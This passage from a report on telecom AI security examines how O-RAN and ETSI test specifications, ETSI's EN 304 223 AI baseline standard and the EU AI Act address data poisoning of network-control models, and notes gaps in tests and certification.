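Several entries, including adversarial training and distillation, are techniques. An operator can check whether a supplier used them, but in the experiments described earlier, both worked well against some attacks and badly against others. The entry "data poisoning prevention" describes a result, which a supplier can promise only for a specified attacker and amount of false data.

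Tests are further behind. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Test Specifications* (2025), which republishes version 7 of the O-RAN ALLIANCE's tests, has a chapter on machine-learning security, but its clause on data poisoning is marked "Void" and contains no test. The edition does include a test of whether the near-real-time RIC validates data arriving over E2, but this validation does not catch plausible false values.

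The O-RAN ALLIANCE's tests reached version 13 in July 2026. The ALLIANCE describes new tests for MACsec, certificates, malformed messages, access control and logging, but mentions none for AI or poisoning. An earlier version may have filled the empty clause, so a buyer should check the current text before assuming that a compliant product has passed such a test.

Certification does not yet fill the gap either. In July 2026 the O-RAN ALLIANCE introduced a security certificate for radio units, with a fixed list of requirements and tests. Radio units do not host xApps or rApps, so the certificate provides no evidence about the models that control the network. The ALLIANCE also planned test lists for the distributed unit and the management platform for 2026, but did not mention the near-real-time RIC.

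### ETSI's baseline standard for AI

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2026) covers AI systems in any industry, except those built only for research. Its 13 principles span a system's life from design to disposal. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards. A companion document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess whether a system conforms.

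The standard's April 2025 forerunner, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has the same 13 principles. The table compares the forerunner's provisions with the test procedure above. Their wording may differ slightly from the final standard's. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

| Part of the procedure | Closest provision |
|---|---|
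| Attacker's position and knowledge | Developers and operators shall analyse threats, and their threat models should address poisoning |
| Split by time and site | None |
| Adaptive attacker | Systems shall withstand adversarial attacks; testers should be independent |
| Effect on service | Developers and operators should monitor performance over time |
| Delay at full load | None |
| Attacks, faults and drift | Operators should analyse logs for anomalies, including those due to drift or poisoning |
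| Response | Developers and operators shall create, test and maintain incident and recovery plans; operators should be able to restore a known good state |

The forerunner is strongest on process. It requires data to be checked and sanitised, and developers and operators must repeat this when they revise a model in response to feedback or continuous learning. This covers the sleep loop's retraining on its own telemetry. Operators must also test a system before deployment and re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, such as one inside a purchased xApp.

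The standard sets no figures, however, so two operators could both conform even if one tolerates a hundred times as many false alarms as the other. It also gives no method for telling drift from poisoning and does not say which fallback to use. These omissions are understandable in a standard that has to cover chatbots as well as base stations, but they mean that a telecoms buyer must specify the assumed attacker, the service limits and the maximum delay in the contract.

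### Whether the EU AI Act applies

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. These rules apply to a network-control model only if it counts as high-risk.

The relevant category, in Annex III of the Act, covers AI meant as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, as well as road traffic and utilities, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the category. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that "critical infrastructure" means the essential services of organisations designated as critical under a separate EU directive. An operator would therefore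 first check whether it has been designated.

It is harder to tell whether a model is a safety component. An energy-saving model has no safety purpose, but the consequences of a malfunction can be enough for it to qualify, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. If coverage cells always stay on, a wrong sleep decision mostly slows connections, so the sleep loop probably falls outside the category. A model that could remove coverage from a district, and with it the ability to call an ambulance, is much more likely to qualify. The Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity, which probably excludes a detector of false reports. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the category narrow. All these readings rest on draft guidelines, which were open for comment until 23 July 2026, according to Salgado Areias and de Sousa Costa's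 *Classification of high risk AI systems*.

The rules for this category will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, under an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald, though those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030. A sleep model that retrains every month could lose this exemption if retraining counts as a significant design change. Retraining could also make the operator responsible for meeting Article 15, which applies to providers, because ETSI points out that an operator that changes an AI system may count as its provider under the Act.
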